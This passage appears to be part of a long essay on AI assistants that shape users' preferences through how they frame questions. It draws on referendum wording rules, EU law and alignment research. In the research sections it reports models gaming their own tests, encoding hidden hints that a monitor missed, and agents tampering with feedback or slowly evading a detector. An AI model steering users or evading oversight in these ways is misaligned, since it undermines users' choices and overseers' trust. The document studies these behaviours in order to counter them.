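Perhaps the woman herself should decide whether the assistant treated her fairly. Sunstein and Thaler want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users after a change whether they approve of it.

A person's judgement of an AI system's influence may itself be a result of that influence. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who ends up endorsing her assistant's influence on her eating, though her earlier self might have considered it manipulative. Asking her afterwards whether she approves shows only that the influence worked.

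Approval can be uninformative even if nobody has tried to produce it. Suppose that 80% of people who turn down a job in another city are glad of their decision a year later, and so are 80% of those who accept. An assistant will then have an approval rate of 80% whether it steers everyone towards staying, steers everyone towards going, or doesn't steer anyone. People who defended choosing a photograph they had not chosen would probably defend a decision about a job at least as readily.

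Asking in advance avoids some of this. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Facebook asking people how much time they want to spend on it next month and taking the answer into account. But a company may not like the answer, and the advance question is framed too. Asking in advance also works best for people who already have a view. The woman might know in January that she wants to spend less time on her phone but have no idea how she would weigh a choir against a salary.

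Susser and colleagues consider how people would feel if they later learned why someone had influenced them. The woman could be glad she stayed and still be angry that the assistant asked about losses to save itself work. The question gave her a preference for staying but probably didn't change how she feels about being steered, so her opinion of the assistant's method is less circular than her opinion of the result.

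She can only give that opinion once she knows the facts. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, between 76% and 87% of people, depending on the group, rated the chatbots with hidden objectives as helpful. An assistant that she has used for years might also have changed how much steering she will accept. In that case, it would be better to describe the practice to people who have never used the assistant and ask whether they would agree to it. Framing would affect their answers too, but the assistant wouldn't have chosen the framing.

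### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system if four conditions all hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
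2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The woman can hear the question, so it isn't subliminal. Whether it is purposefully manipulative depends on whose purpose counts. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), written while the law was a draft, proposes reading "purposefully" in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. It defines incentive and intent much as Carroll and colleagues do. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer a system's intent from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or effects someone should have foreseen.

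The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 take a similarly broad approach. They cover techniques that objectively aim to undermine people's free choice, even if no human intended this, and recognise that a system can learn such techniques in training. On that reading, the cheap question could meet the first condition, but the coin toss and the stable question almost certainly couldn't. Disclosure would help the company's case, mainly because it is hard to argue that an assistant impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision if it told her how its question might sway her.

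Requiring that she would otherwise have decided differently brings back the baseline problem. The company could say that she might have stayed even if the assistant had asked nothing. A regulator could reply with the retraining test, which estimates how many users would have decided differently if staying had been no cheaper, but can't identify them.

The requirement of significant harm is probably the greatest obstacle. If staying and going are equally good for the woman, the assistant hasn't harmed her by swaying her choice. Selective elicitation makes harm easier to prove, because the person's choice can be compared with a right answer, but a slightly worse pair of headphones is hardly a significant harm. The prohibition is more likely to apply to an assistant whose one-sided questions lead people into ruinous loans or away from medical treatment they need. The Act also mentions harm to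 groups and harm that builds up over time, so a regulator might argue that many small losses add up to a significant harm.

Even then, manipulation would be difficult to prove. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that personalised marketing undermines the usual legal test of how a reasonable person would react, because companies aim each message at a specific person at a specific moment. Companies may also produce too many versions to monitor. The problem is worse when an assistant writes a new question for each user, because a court may have only one conversation to examine, and the same wording could have been chosen at random.

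## Rules for neutral wording in referendums and surveys

It is hard to prove after a conversation that an assistant chose its question for the wrong reason. For referendums, several countries have someone check the question before the vote. The check applies whatever the government's motives, which is useful because a government that calls a referendum often wants a particular answer.

### How the UK checks a question

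Under section 104 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*, the Electoral Commission, an independent body that reports to Parliament, advises on the wording of UK referendum questions, but Parliament makes the final decision. When a bill sets out a question, the Commission must publish any views it has on the question's "intelligibility" as soon as it reasonably can. According to the Act's explanatory notes, this is meant to let Parliament consider those views while it debates the bill. A minister who sets the question in secondary legislation must consult the Commission first. The Commission also considers any explanation that comes before the question on the ballot paper.

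Section 104 doesn't mention neutrality. The Electoral Commission added that in its own guidelines, which it applied in *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010). Under these guidelines, a question should be easy to understand, to the point and unambiguous, and it shouldn't mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer. The Commission thinks it can suggest changes to a question's language, structure and framing, but not to its substance.

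Checking the Welsh question took about ten weeks. Researchers gave people the draft ballot paper, had them answer it as if voting, and asked them to mark any words they found difficult. They then asked people what they thought the question meant and how they would improve it. Some people had read "devolved areas" as "deprived areas". A few had voted No because they thought the question was about independence or new taxes, and said they would have voted Yes if they had understood it. By Bernheim and Rangel's test, those votes were mistakes, and clearer wording could prevent them without anyone deciding what the voters ought to want.

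Neutrality was more difficult. The draft began "Do you agree", which some people heard as "Do you agree with me?" and felt made it harder to say no. However, they raised this only after the researchers had asked them to look for leading wording, and that request could itself have nudged them slightly towards this answer.

The Commission's first choice was a question beginning with "Should". But the answers in Welsh would be "it should" and "it should not", which would make poor campaign slogans and wouldn't match the English ballot. It recommended "Do you want" instead, which it judged equally neutral, but admitted that it had not had time to test parts of its redraft on voters.

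### Scotland drops "agree"

The same phrase came up when the Scottish Government, which supported independence, proposed to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes how the company tested the question for the Commission in late 2012, in 203 interviews and ten focus groups with 62 people. Participants found the question clear and could vote as they intended. But both supporters and opponents of independence thought that "Do you agree" leaned towards Yes. They didn't expect it to affect the result much, because it would probably sway only people who were very undecided or "easily led". Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and so did the Commission.

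McEwen, in *A Question of Fairness?*, notes that the Scottish Government and both campaigns accepted the change immediately. The government's party had a majority in the Scottish Parliament, which had the final decision, so it could probably have kept its own wording. *'Your Scotland, Your Referendum'* (2012), the Scottish Government's analysis of responses to a public consultation, records one reason to give way. Some supporters of independence wanted all parties to agree on the question, so that opponents would have no reason to challenge a Yes vote. A government that needs the losing side to accept the result has something to gain by giving up control of the wording. The owner of an AI assistant has much less to gain, because the assistant's users rarely find out what they would have chosen if asked a different question.

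The interviews couldn't show how many votes the wording would change. Polls give some idea. Michael Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions polls, had tried three wordings, and Ashcroft (2013), in *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question*, reported the results:

| Wording | For independence | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that Scotland should be independent? | 41% | 59% |
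| Do you agree or disagree that it should? | 39% | 61% |
| Should Scotland become independent, or stay in the UK? | 33% | 67% |

Ashcroft thought even the words "or disagree" could be crucial in a close campaign. But if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. The eight-point gap between the first and last wordings is more convincing. It suggests that the wording decided the answer for about 8% of people, compared with 50% in the original disease problem. Scotland eventually used none of these three wordings. It voted against independence in 2014 by 55% to 45%, so eight points could have changed the outcome, but voters had heard a long campaign by then.

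### The EU vote becomes remain or leave

A 2013 bill proposed a referendum asking people whether they thought the UK should be a member of the European Union. According to Kippin and Berry (2013), the Electoral Commission found that a few people didn't know the UK was already in the EU, and that the question didn't make this clear. The Commission offered two alternatives. One asked, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" and kept the answers Yes and No. The other added "or leave the European Union" and replaced Yes and No with options to remain or leave.

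The government chose the yes/no version for its own bill in 2015. The Electoral Commission tested it in five focus groups and 89 interviews, then recommended the other one. People's two main complaints about the yes/no version were that it mentioned only remaining and that it made Yes the answer for keeping things as they were. The Commission didn't think the question was "significantly leading", but it worried that campaigners for leaving, and some of the public, would doubt the legitimacy of the result, especially if the country voted to remain.

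The government accepted the advice. Renwick and Hazell, in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions for the future conduct*, think it was right to, but question how the Commission reached its advice. Many members of the public who wrote to the Commission seemed to be following the lead of UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU, while the Labour Party, which wanted to stay, made no official submission. The Commission recognised that these responses might not represent the public, but it still took them into account.

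Renwick and Hazell also suspected that the new wording would help one side during the campaign. "Leave" fits easily into a slogan, and a group called Vote Leave had already formed, while the campaign to remain had called itself Britain Stronger in Europe. A question can therefore be balanced on the ballot paper and still affect the months of campaigning before the vote. The country voted to leave by 52% to 48%, and there is no way to know how it would have voted on the yes/no question.

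In both the Scottish and the EU cases, people understood the original question but thought it was unfair, so the Commission changed it. The Commission wanted a wording that both sides could accept. This aim is more achievable than finding the wording that reveals what voters really want, and it makes sense even if some voters have no settled view.

Experts disagree about what neutral wording looks like, though. The Venice Commission, which advises countries in Europe and beyond on constitutional law, says in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) that voters must be able to answer "solely by yes, no or a blank vote". The UK adopted the remain-or-leave question for the sake of neutrality, but that wording would break this rule. It was also unusual. Renwick and Hazell count 264 referendums in independent democracies since 1990, and only six didn't use a yes/no question.

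### Other ways to constrain the asker

The Venice Commission also considers it essential for an impartial body to check a question's clarity in advance. It says questions should not suggest an answer, particularly by mentioning the presumed consequences of a vote. If the woman's assistant followed that rule, it couldn't ask what she would regret losing or enjoy gaining by moving. It could ask only whether she wants the job, and her answer would then depend on whatever else had prompted her.

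Canada's Clarity Act of 2000 has a stronger penalty, but its judge is less neutral because it is the parliament of the country that separatists want to leave. According to the text published by the Department of Justice Canada, the House of Commons considers any question that a province plans to ask about leaving the country and votes on whether it is clear. The federal government may not negotiate a province's departure after a vote on an unclear question, which gives separatists a strong reason to ask plainly.

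A government can also avoid the check by asking a slightly different question. In October 2026, Alberta asked voters whether the province should remain in Canada or begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. *Alberta Premier Smith's government formalizes Oct. 19 separation question* (Johnson and Farrell, 2026) reports Prime Minister Mark Carney's view that this "question about a question" didn't invoke the Clarity Act because the vote was non-binding.

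Alberta's ballot shows what can happen when the asker controls the wording. Wesley (2026), in *Ten Questions, One Real Decision*, writes that the premier, Danielle Smith, chose both what to ask and how to frame it. Besides the question on separation, there were nine others, and her government campaigned for a Yes to all nine. One asked whether Alberta should take more control over immigration to bring it down to "more sustainable levels", favour economic migrants and give Albertans priority for new jobs (full text in The Canadian Press, *Separation, immigration, the Constitution*, 2026). A voter who liked only one of these aims could not say so. In CBA National's *A ballot of word salads* (2026), the law professor Karine Millaire says that putting immigration and federal powers on the same ballot encouraged people to think critically about Alberta's place in Canada just as they were voting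 on separation.

The wording of the separation question itself probably mattered less. The Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) reports a poll of 800 people in May. On the official question, 60% were for staying and 35% for starting the process, although half found the question confusing. When the pollsters asked whether Alberta should stay or leave, 67% chose to stay and 30% to leave. Part of this gap may not be a framing effect, since someone can want a binding vote and still plan to vote for staying. In October, about 75% voted to remain, according to preliminary results in CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026). That was about 15 points more than on the official question in the poll, roughly twice the 7-point difference between the two questions.

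American states differ in who writes the short title and summary that voters see for a ballot measure. In California, the attorney general writes them, an elected politician who may have a view on the measure. In Colorado, a board of three officials writes them, and anyone unhappy with a title can ask for a rehearing and then appeal to the state's supreme court.

The rules for pollsters are lighter and mostly about disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires its members to publish the exact wording of the questions behind their results. ISO 20252, an international standard, sets requirements for how research companies carry out and document their work, and auditors can certify that a company meets them. A pollster can follow both sets of rules and still ask a loaded question, but readers can see that it was loaded when the wording is published.

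### How much the wording changes

The classic evidence on survey wording comes from a split sample, in which researchers randomly give two groups of people different wordings of a question. Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941) reported a survey that asked one group of Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and a similar group whether it should "forbid" them. In the first group, 62% said the country should not allow the speeches, while only 46% of the second group said it should forbid them.

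Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and still found a substantial gap. The linguist Bregje Holleman later found that the gap varies by topic. Holleman argues that both questions measure the same attitude, but people translate it into yes or no differently because "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Someone mildly opposed to the speeches can therefore say no to both questions. On this account, the wording doesn't construct the preference, but a value learner that recorded only the yes or no would still misjudge how many people were opposed.

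People give these survey answers in seconds, while voters have usually had longer to think. In *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan used a survey experiment to compare different ballot wordings for the same measures. The wording could change people's support, but it had less effect when they had also received the kind of information that campaigns provide. This fits the view of Ipsos' participants that a biased question would mainly affect people who hadn't made up their minds.

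It also suggests that an AI system's wording should matter most before a person has heard other people's arguments about a choice. A woman who has discussed a job offer with her sister, her choir and her employer has heard such arguments, much as voters do during a campaign. If she opens the assistant an hour after getting the offer, the wording of its question may be the first influence on her decision.

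### What AI developers could copy

Referendum rules would transfer most easily to annotation. A developer that collects comparisons from annotators asks thousands of people the same question and fixes the wording in advance, much as a government does in a referendum. An outside body could review the question, the answer format and the instructions before anyone starts work. For instance, it could look at whether annotators may call a tie, and whether the developer asks them which reply they prefer or which reflects better decision-making.

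The reviewer's advice would carry less weight than the Electoral Commission's. The Commission can't impose a wording either, but it publishes its advice while Parliament is still debating the question, so opponents can see if the government ignores it. A company could keep a review private if it disliked the findings. The Commission also answers to Parliament, not to the ministers whose questions it checks, whereas a company would normally choose and pay its own reviewer.

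Copying the Commission's tests would not be enough. They reveal misunderstandings and wording that people recognise as unfair. In Wales, the research deliberately examined the question, not how people would vote. Someone who reads that a programme will save 200 lives is unlikely to complain of bias, because she doesn't know how she would have answered the other version. The wording is also short and easy to understand, so it might well pass the tests.

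A large enough split sample could detect such an effect. If Ipsos had divided its 265 participants between two wordings and counted their votes, it could have reliably detected only a gap of about 17 percentage points or more. Detecting a gap of two points takes nearly 10,000 people per wording. Few referendum testers could afford that, but a company with millions of users could easily do it. The company could also test wordings on real decisions, while a referendum has to put the same question to everyone. This is the only respect in which AI developers are clearly better placed than governments to test their questions.

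They would still have to choose which question to use, because the result would show only how far apart the answers are. In the referendums, the Commission could look for a wording acceptable to both sides because each answer had organised supporters. They can't do the same here, because nobody campaigns for the woman to stay.

This also weakens any right to challenge a question. A challenge depends on somebody who can see the question and has a reason to object, and Labour's silence in 2015 shows that even a major party with a clear interest may not bother. If a shopping assistant asked about comfort and battery life but never about sound, a company that makes better-sounding headphones would have good reason to complain, provided it could see the questions. But in a conversation about a job or a medical treatment, often only the user could object, and she doesn't know which questions the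 assistant rejected.

Publishing the wording works well for fixed questions, such as those put to annotators or a shopping assistant's opening question. It would let outsiders reword the question and measure how the answers change, as they can with a poll. But most of an assistant's questions aren't fixed. The company can publish the instructions it gives the model, but those wouldn't show habits the model picked up in training, and publishing the conversations would compromise users' privacy.

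### One public question and millions of private ones

By September 2015, more than fourteen years after section 104 came into force, the Electoral Commission had published 11 reports on referendum questions. An assistant can write that many questions in a minute, each based on what one person has just told it. Testers could not check every question, so they would have to test the system that writes them by running it through many simulated conversations and comparing its questions.

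Testing an assistant's questions for neutrality is feasible, but it requires a different kind of test. A referendum question is either slanted or not, and any slant is the same for every voter. An assistant's questions can be balanced overall and still favour the easier task, if it asks about the gains from a move only when the move is easy to arrange. To find that pattern, a tester would need to know how much work each answer would create for the assistant or how much it would earn the assistant's owner. The Electoral Commission never needs this information, because everyone knows which result a government wants.

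Assistants also combine roles that referendum law tries to keep apart. The UK has someone check the referendum question, and it also restricts what the government may publish shortly before the vote. In 2015, ministers wanted an exemption that would let them state a position on the EU "in restrained and moderate terms", but the House of Commons voted it down by 312 to 285 (Renwick and Hazell). The woman's assistant chooses the question and also finds the rents, summarises the contract and describes the city, so even a neutral question would do little good if the assistant had spent the previous ten minutes talking about the sea.

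A ballot also ends once the voter has marked it, but an assistant can keep asking. If the woman says she wants to go, her assistant can ask whether she has thought about her friends, and if she says she wants to stay, it can send the email without another question. Each question may be fair by itself, and checking on a big decision is often good practice. The bias comes from asking again only after the inconvenient answer. Governments sometimes do this too, as Ireland did when it voted on the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and again in 2009, but the whole country could see that it was being asked twice.

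## Proposals for limiting the learner's choice

Developers could build limits into the assistant itself instead of checking its questions from outside. Researchers have proposed removing its reward for steering people, letting it act only on preferences that stay the same when a choice is framed in several ways, and setting standards for how it may change what someone wants.

### Cutting the path through the person

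Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving a system no credit for reward that it gains by changing a person. They start with a diagram in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. For the woman with the job offer, the assistant's question affects its reward along at least two paths:

question → what the assistant knows → reward

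question → what she wants → reward

The assistant has a reason to ask questions because the answers improve its knowledge of what the user wants. But a question can also change what the user wants, which gives the assistant a reason to choose whichever question makes its job easier. A developer can't prevent questions from affecting people, but can calculate the assistant's reward as if the question hadn't changed what the user wants.

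Let Z(a) be what the user wants after the assistant takes action a, and Z(d) what she would have wanted after some default action d. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), where U is the reward. A path-specific objective maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(d)).

Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 10 for arranging a move she wants, 1 for declining a job she doesn't want, and 0 for acting against her wishes. The default is to ask about losses, which would lead her to want to stay. Under ordinary training, the assistant can ask about gains, which leads her to want the move, and then arrange it for a reward of 10. Under the path-specific objective, arranging the move gets 0, because the reward is calculated from the wish to stay that she would have had under the default. The assistant therefore does best by declining the job, and asking about gains doesn't increase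 its reward. Someone still has to choose the default, as in Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual learning, a special case of this method.

A small simulation shows that the method still lets an agent take advantage of changes it causes by accident. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long route. But if it knocks the person in by accident, it takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, because the agent had no reason to cause the change it is responding to. Similarly, if the woman's assistant happened to ask about gains and she then wanted to go, it would arrange the move.

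They also tried the method on simulated recommender systems, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes, but didn't stop it, without making recommendations meaningfully less accurate. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which makes them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A path-specific objective only stops rewarding deliberate influence, while Carroll and colleagues' penalty for departing from safe shifts would also discourage this accidental influence.

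The method therefore protects people only if accidental influence does them little harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already hold them under pressure from many directions. A constructed preference has little of this stability. If either question would settle what the woman wants, any assistant that asks one of them will influence her, whether or not it gains by doing so.

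Accidental influence can also favor one choice. If questions about gains happen to draw longer and more informative answers, an assistant will ask those questions to learn more, and more people will move. In practice, developers also can't tell from experiments alone how much of the reward came through each path over more than one step, so they need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change. The two paths are also hard to tell apart when the woman forms her preference while answering, because the same answer both informs the assistant and settles what she wants.

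Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) used similar diagrams in *Honesty is the best policy* to define deception and then to reduce it in language models and other systems trained by reinforcement learning.

### Separating the question from the payoff

A simpler remedy is to keep the reward for a task from reinforcing the question that came before it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a model on each step separately. The reward for a step is its immediate score plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, made without seeing what happened next. An assistant trained this way would not be rewarded for a question merely because it led to an easy task.

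One experiment with MONA closely resembles the choice of a convenient preference. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a programming request into a set of tests, then wrote code and earned points when the code passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its code passed these but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones.

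In another test, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the same teacher's finances more doubtfully if she was English than if she was Welsh, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed the hints. The model trained with MONA didn't give these hints, but they returned when the researchers graded each rewrite by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the case. A developer who graded an assistant's questions by how well the conversations ended could undo MONA's benefit in the same way.

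MONA doesn't help when a model can carry out the whole trick in one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy. The same is true of an assistant that frames a choice and recommends an option in the same reply. The method also leaves the choice of frame to the overseer, who has to decide which question is better before anyone has answered it. The researchers don't recommend it for current systems because it may reduce performance by preventing a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

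In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action a system takes from the action it asks about. They imagine an assistant that regularly surveys its user's satisfaction and could learn to make her easier to satisfy. In their method, the system independently picks two actions at each step, carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that approval. Suppose flattery adds five points to every rating the user gives. Those points would ordinarily be credited to flattery, but here they are credited to whichever action the system asked about, so over many steps flattery gains no advantage.

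This was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The feedback the agent received depended on the positions of some blocks, which it could move.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
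| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding approval one step at a time, and the rest came from asking about a separate action. In a version that used Q-learning, asking about a separate action reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent that faced a detector learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time.

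In this experiment, a neural network that had learned the true rewards gave the approval, so the results don't show how people would respond. The method's guarantee also assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues admit is too strong for many real settings. That assumption is certainly wrong for framing, because a question about gains makes moving look better and staying look worse, so the influence doesn't cancel out.

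### Acting only on answers that agree

Developers can limit how the assistant acts on its incentive instead of changing the incentive. They could have it ask each person under several balanced frames and act only if her answers agree, which is roughly Bernheim and Rangel's test for when one option is unambiguously better. An example can use the earlier figures for job decisions, assuming that nobody defies the frame and that answering one question doesn't affect the answer to the other.

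| Rule | Go | Stay | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about gains | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Ask about losses | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| Ask both and act on agreement | 41% | 37% | 22% |

An assistant that chooses which question to ask can steer 22% of people to either outcome. The agreement rule prevents any steering but leaves those people without a decision.

Leaving someone undecided isn't neutral, though. If the employer wants an answer by Friday and treats silence as a refusal, all the undecided people stay. That brings the total who stay to 59%, the same as if everyone had been asked about losses. The developer would have unintentionally adopted the losses frame, and an assistant that does better when people stay would lose nothing.

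The rule also defers decisions when people are merely inconsistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes how 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The researchers repeated six of the cases, twice in each of three to five sessions. Depending on the case, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. If everyone were equally inconsistent and each departure were independent, two answers to the same case would disagree this often:

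Most consistent case: 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11%

Least consistent case: 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 32%

A rule that requires agreement could therefore leave many people undecided even if the wording never changed. People were least consistent about cases where many considerations conflicted, and these are probably the decisions they most want help with. Asking each question several times would average out some of the noise, but few users would put up with it.

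When the woman's answers disagree, the assistant could try to keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should do more of this as it becomes less sure what a person wants. They suggest measuring how strongly the person's actions influence the futures she can reach. The woman's assistant might ask the employer for another fortnight, arrange a visit to the city and look for a flat with a short lease. Each of these steps has drawbacks, and the employer may refuse. The steps can also influence her. The assistant would choose the weekend of the visit, and a sunny one might settle the matter as surely as a question about the sea.

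Somebody also has to choose the set of frames. "What would you enjoy about moving?" and "What would you regret missing if you stayed?" both draw attention to reasons for going, although they appear to cover gains and losses. An assistant that wrote its own pair could get agreement on almost anything. Adding more frames makes this harder, but the rule then reaches a decision for fewer people. The rule works best if someone with no stake in the answer fixes the frames in advance, although people are still exposed to that person's choices.

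### Judging how a preference came about

A system could also respect a person's second-order preferences, meaning her preferences about what she wants and how her wants may change. In January, the woman might say she is happy for friends or experience to change her priorities but doesn't want an assistant to do it. The developer could then forbid the assistant from using methods she has ruled out, whatever she comes to want later. Second-order preferences might explain why nudging Diana off the couch seems better than converting Bob, provided that Diana asked for the nudges beforehand. But people can construct second-order preferences too, and someone who doesn't want an assistant to "influence your priorities" might agree if asked whether it may "help you to grow."

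Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people's values are malleable, and later in the same series of posts asks which changes in them are legitimate. In one set of examples, people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches videos chosen by a recommender system and becomes obsessed with jazz. Ammann judges these cases by how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, which would rule out locking people into their initial preferences.

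An auditor could apply part of this standard without knowing what anyone ought to want, by checking whether users can see that a system is influencing them and can stop the influence. But a change can be acceptable even if people can't control it. People who decide to have a child, for example, can't stop the change in their priorities halfway through. The standard also suits slow changes better than constructed preferences. Someone who forms a view in the ten seconds after a question has little time to redirect the process and may not know it is happening.

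Constructive Alignment, the framework that Kanwal and Tran propose, combines several standards of this kind. The system tries to improve a person's well-being but may not use every means of doing so. Besides limiting how far it may shift her preferences or increase her factual errors, they would limit the conflict it causes between her short-term wants, her goals, her identity and her values. If D(t) measures that conflict at time t, the rule is

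D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … ≤ ε

where ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate and γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflict less weight. Suppose the woman's everyday wants would lead her to stay 80% of the time, while her long-term goals would do so only 30% of the time. If D is simply the gap, it is 0.5. The assistant can reduce it by helping her to act on her goals or by talking her out of them, and this rule treats both as improvements. The limit on shifting her preferences restrains both, but doesn't say which is better.

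No experiments have tested the framework. Kanwal and Tran call it a sketch and leave open how to measure conflict. They would apply the strictest requirements only to systems that stay with a person, adapt to her or influence her heavily. An assistant she consults every week for years might need a theory of her identity, unlike a calculator.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a general-purpose assistant to follow the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by everyone with a stake in how it behaves, instead of aiming to satisfy an individual's preferences. Other systems would follow the standards of their own roles. One rule for assistants might be to raise the main considerations on both sides of a big decision, and to tell the user if her answer seems to depend on how the assistant asked. The woman's assistant could follow this rule without knowing whether she really wants to go. She would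 still have to decide, and the assistant would still have plenty of freedom to choose which considerations to treat as the main ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a direction for research and haven't shown that stakeholders would agree on such standards or that a model trained on them would steer people less. Researchers can at least measure both a system's behavior and its effects, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* did in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. An auditor could use similar methods to check whether an assistant follows a rule about its conduct, but someone would have to write the rule first.

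### Whether the standard needs a question of its own

All these standards have to come from people, and finding out which ones they accept usually means asking them. Their answers may depend on how the question is framed, so whoever frames it could select which standards apply, just as the learner can select which wants it satisfies.

How much this regress matters depends on how many people the wording sways at each level. Suppose wording decides the job question for 22% of people. If a developer asks them which of their two answers should count, and the wording of that question sways a tenth of them, the developer can now steer only 2.2% of people. If the wording of a further question, about how to word that one, sways a tenth of the remainder, the figure falls to 0.22%. Every question still has a frame, but after a few steps the frame hardly matters, so in this case the regress is only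 a practical limit.

If the second question sways everyone whom the first one swayed, the regress is vicious, because the developer can still steer all 22% and further questions of the same kind won't help. Either case is plausible, and a split sample could test which is closer to the truth. Broad values seem fairly persistent, but few people have had to decide how an AI system may change them, and framing tends to be strongest in unfamiliar decisions.

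The regress is also more dangerous if developers derive the standard from the same approval used to train the assistant. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* tested a preference model, a type of reward model used to train AI assistants, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out replies that could undermine a user's control over her own life. In some prompts, the user left a value judgment to the assistant. The preference model sometimes favoured a disempowering reply over a better one, possibly because people like such replies in the short term. A standard fitted to those judgments might permit the influence it was meant to prevent.

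Negotiating a standard in public brings in people who can object to the frame, though it doesn't remove the frame either. Suppose a company drafted a rule on how assistants should discuss job offers. Employers, unions and people who regret having moved would probably each notice a different slant. They could argue about the wording for months before any assistant used it, whereas the woman sees one question and has until Friday to answer the employer.
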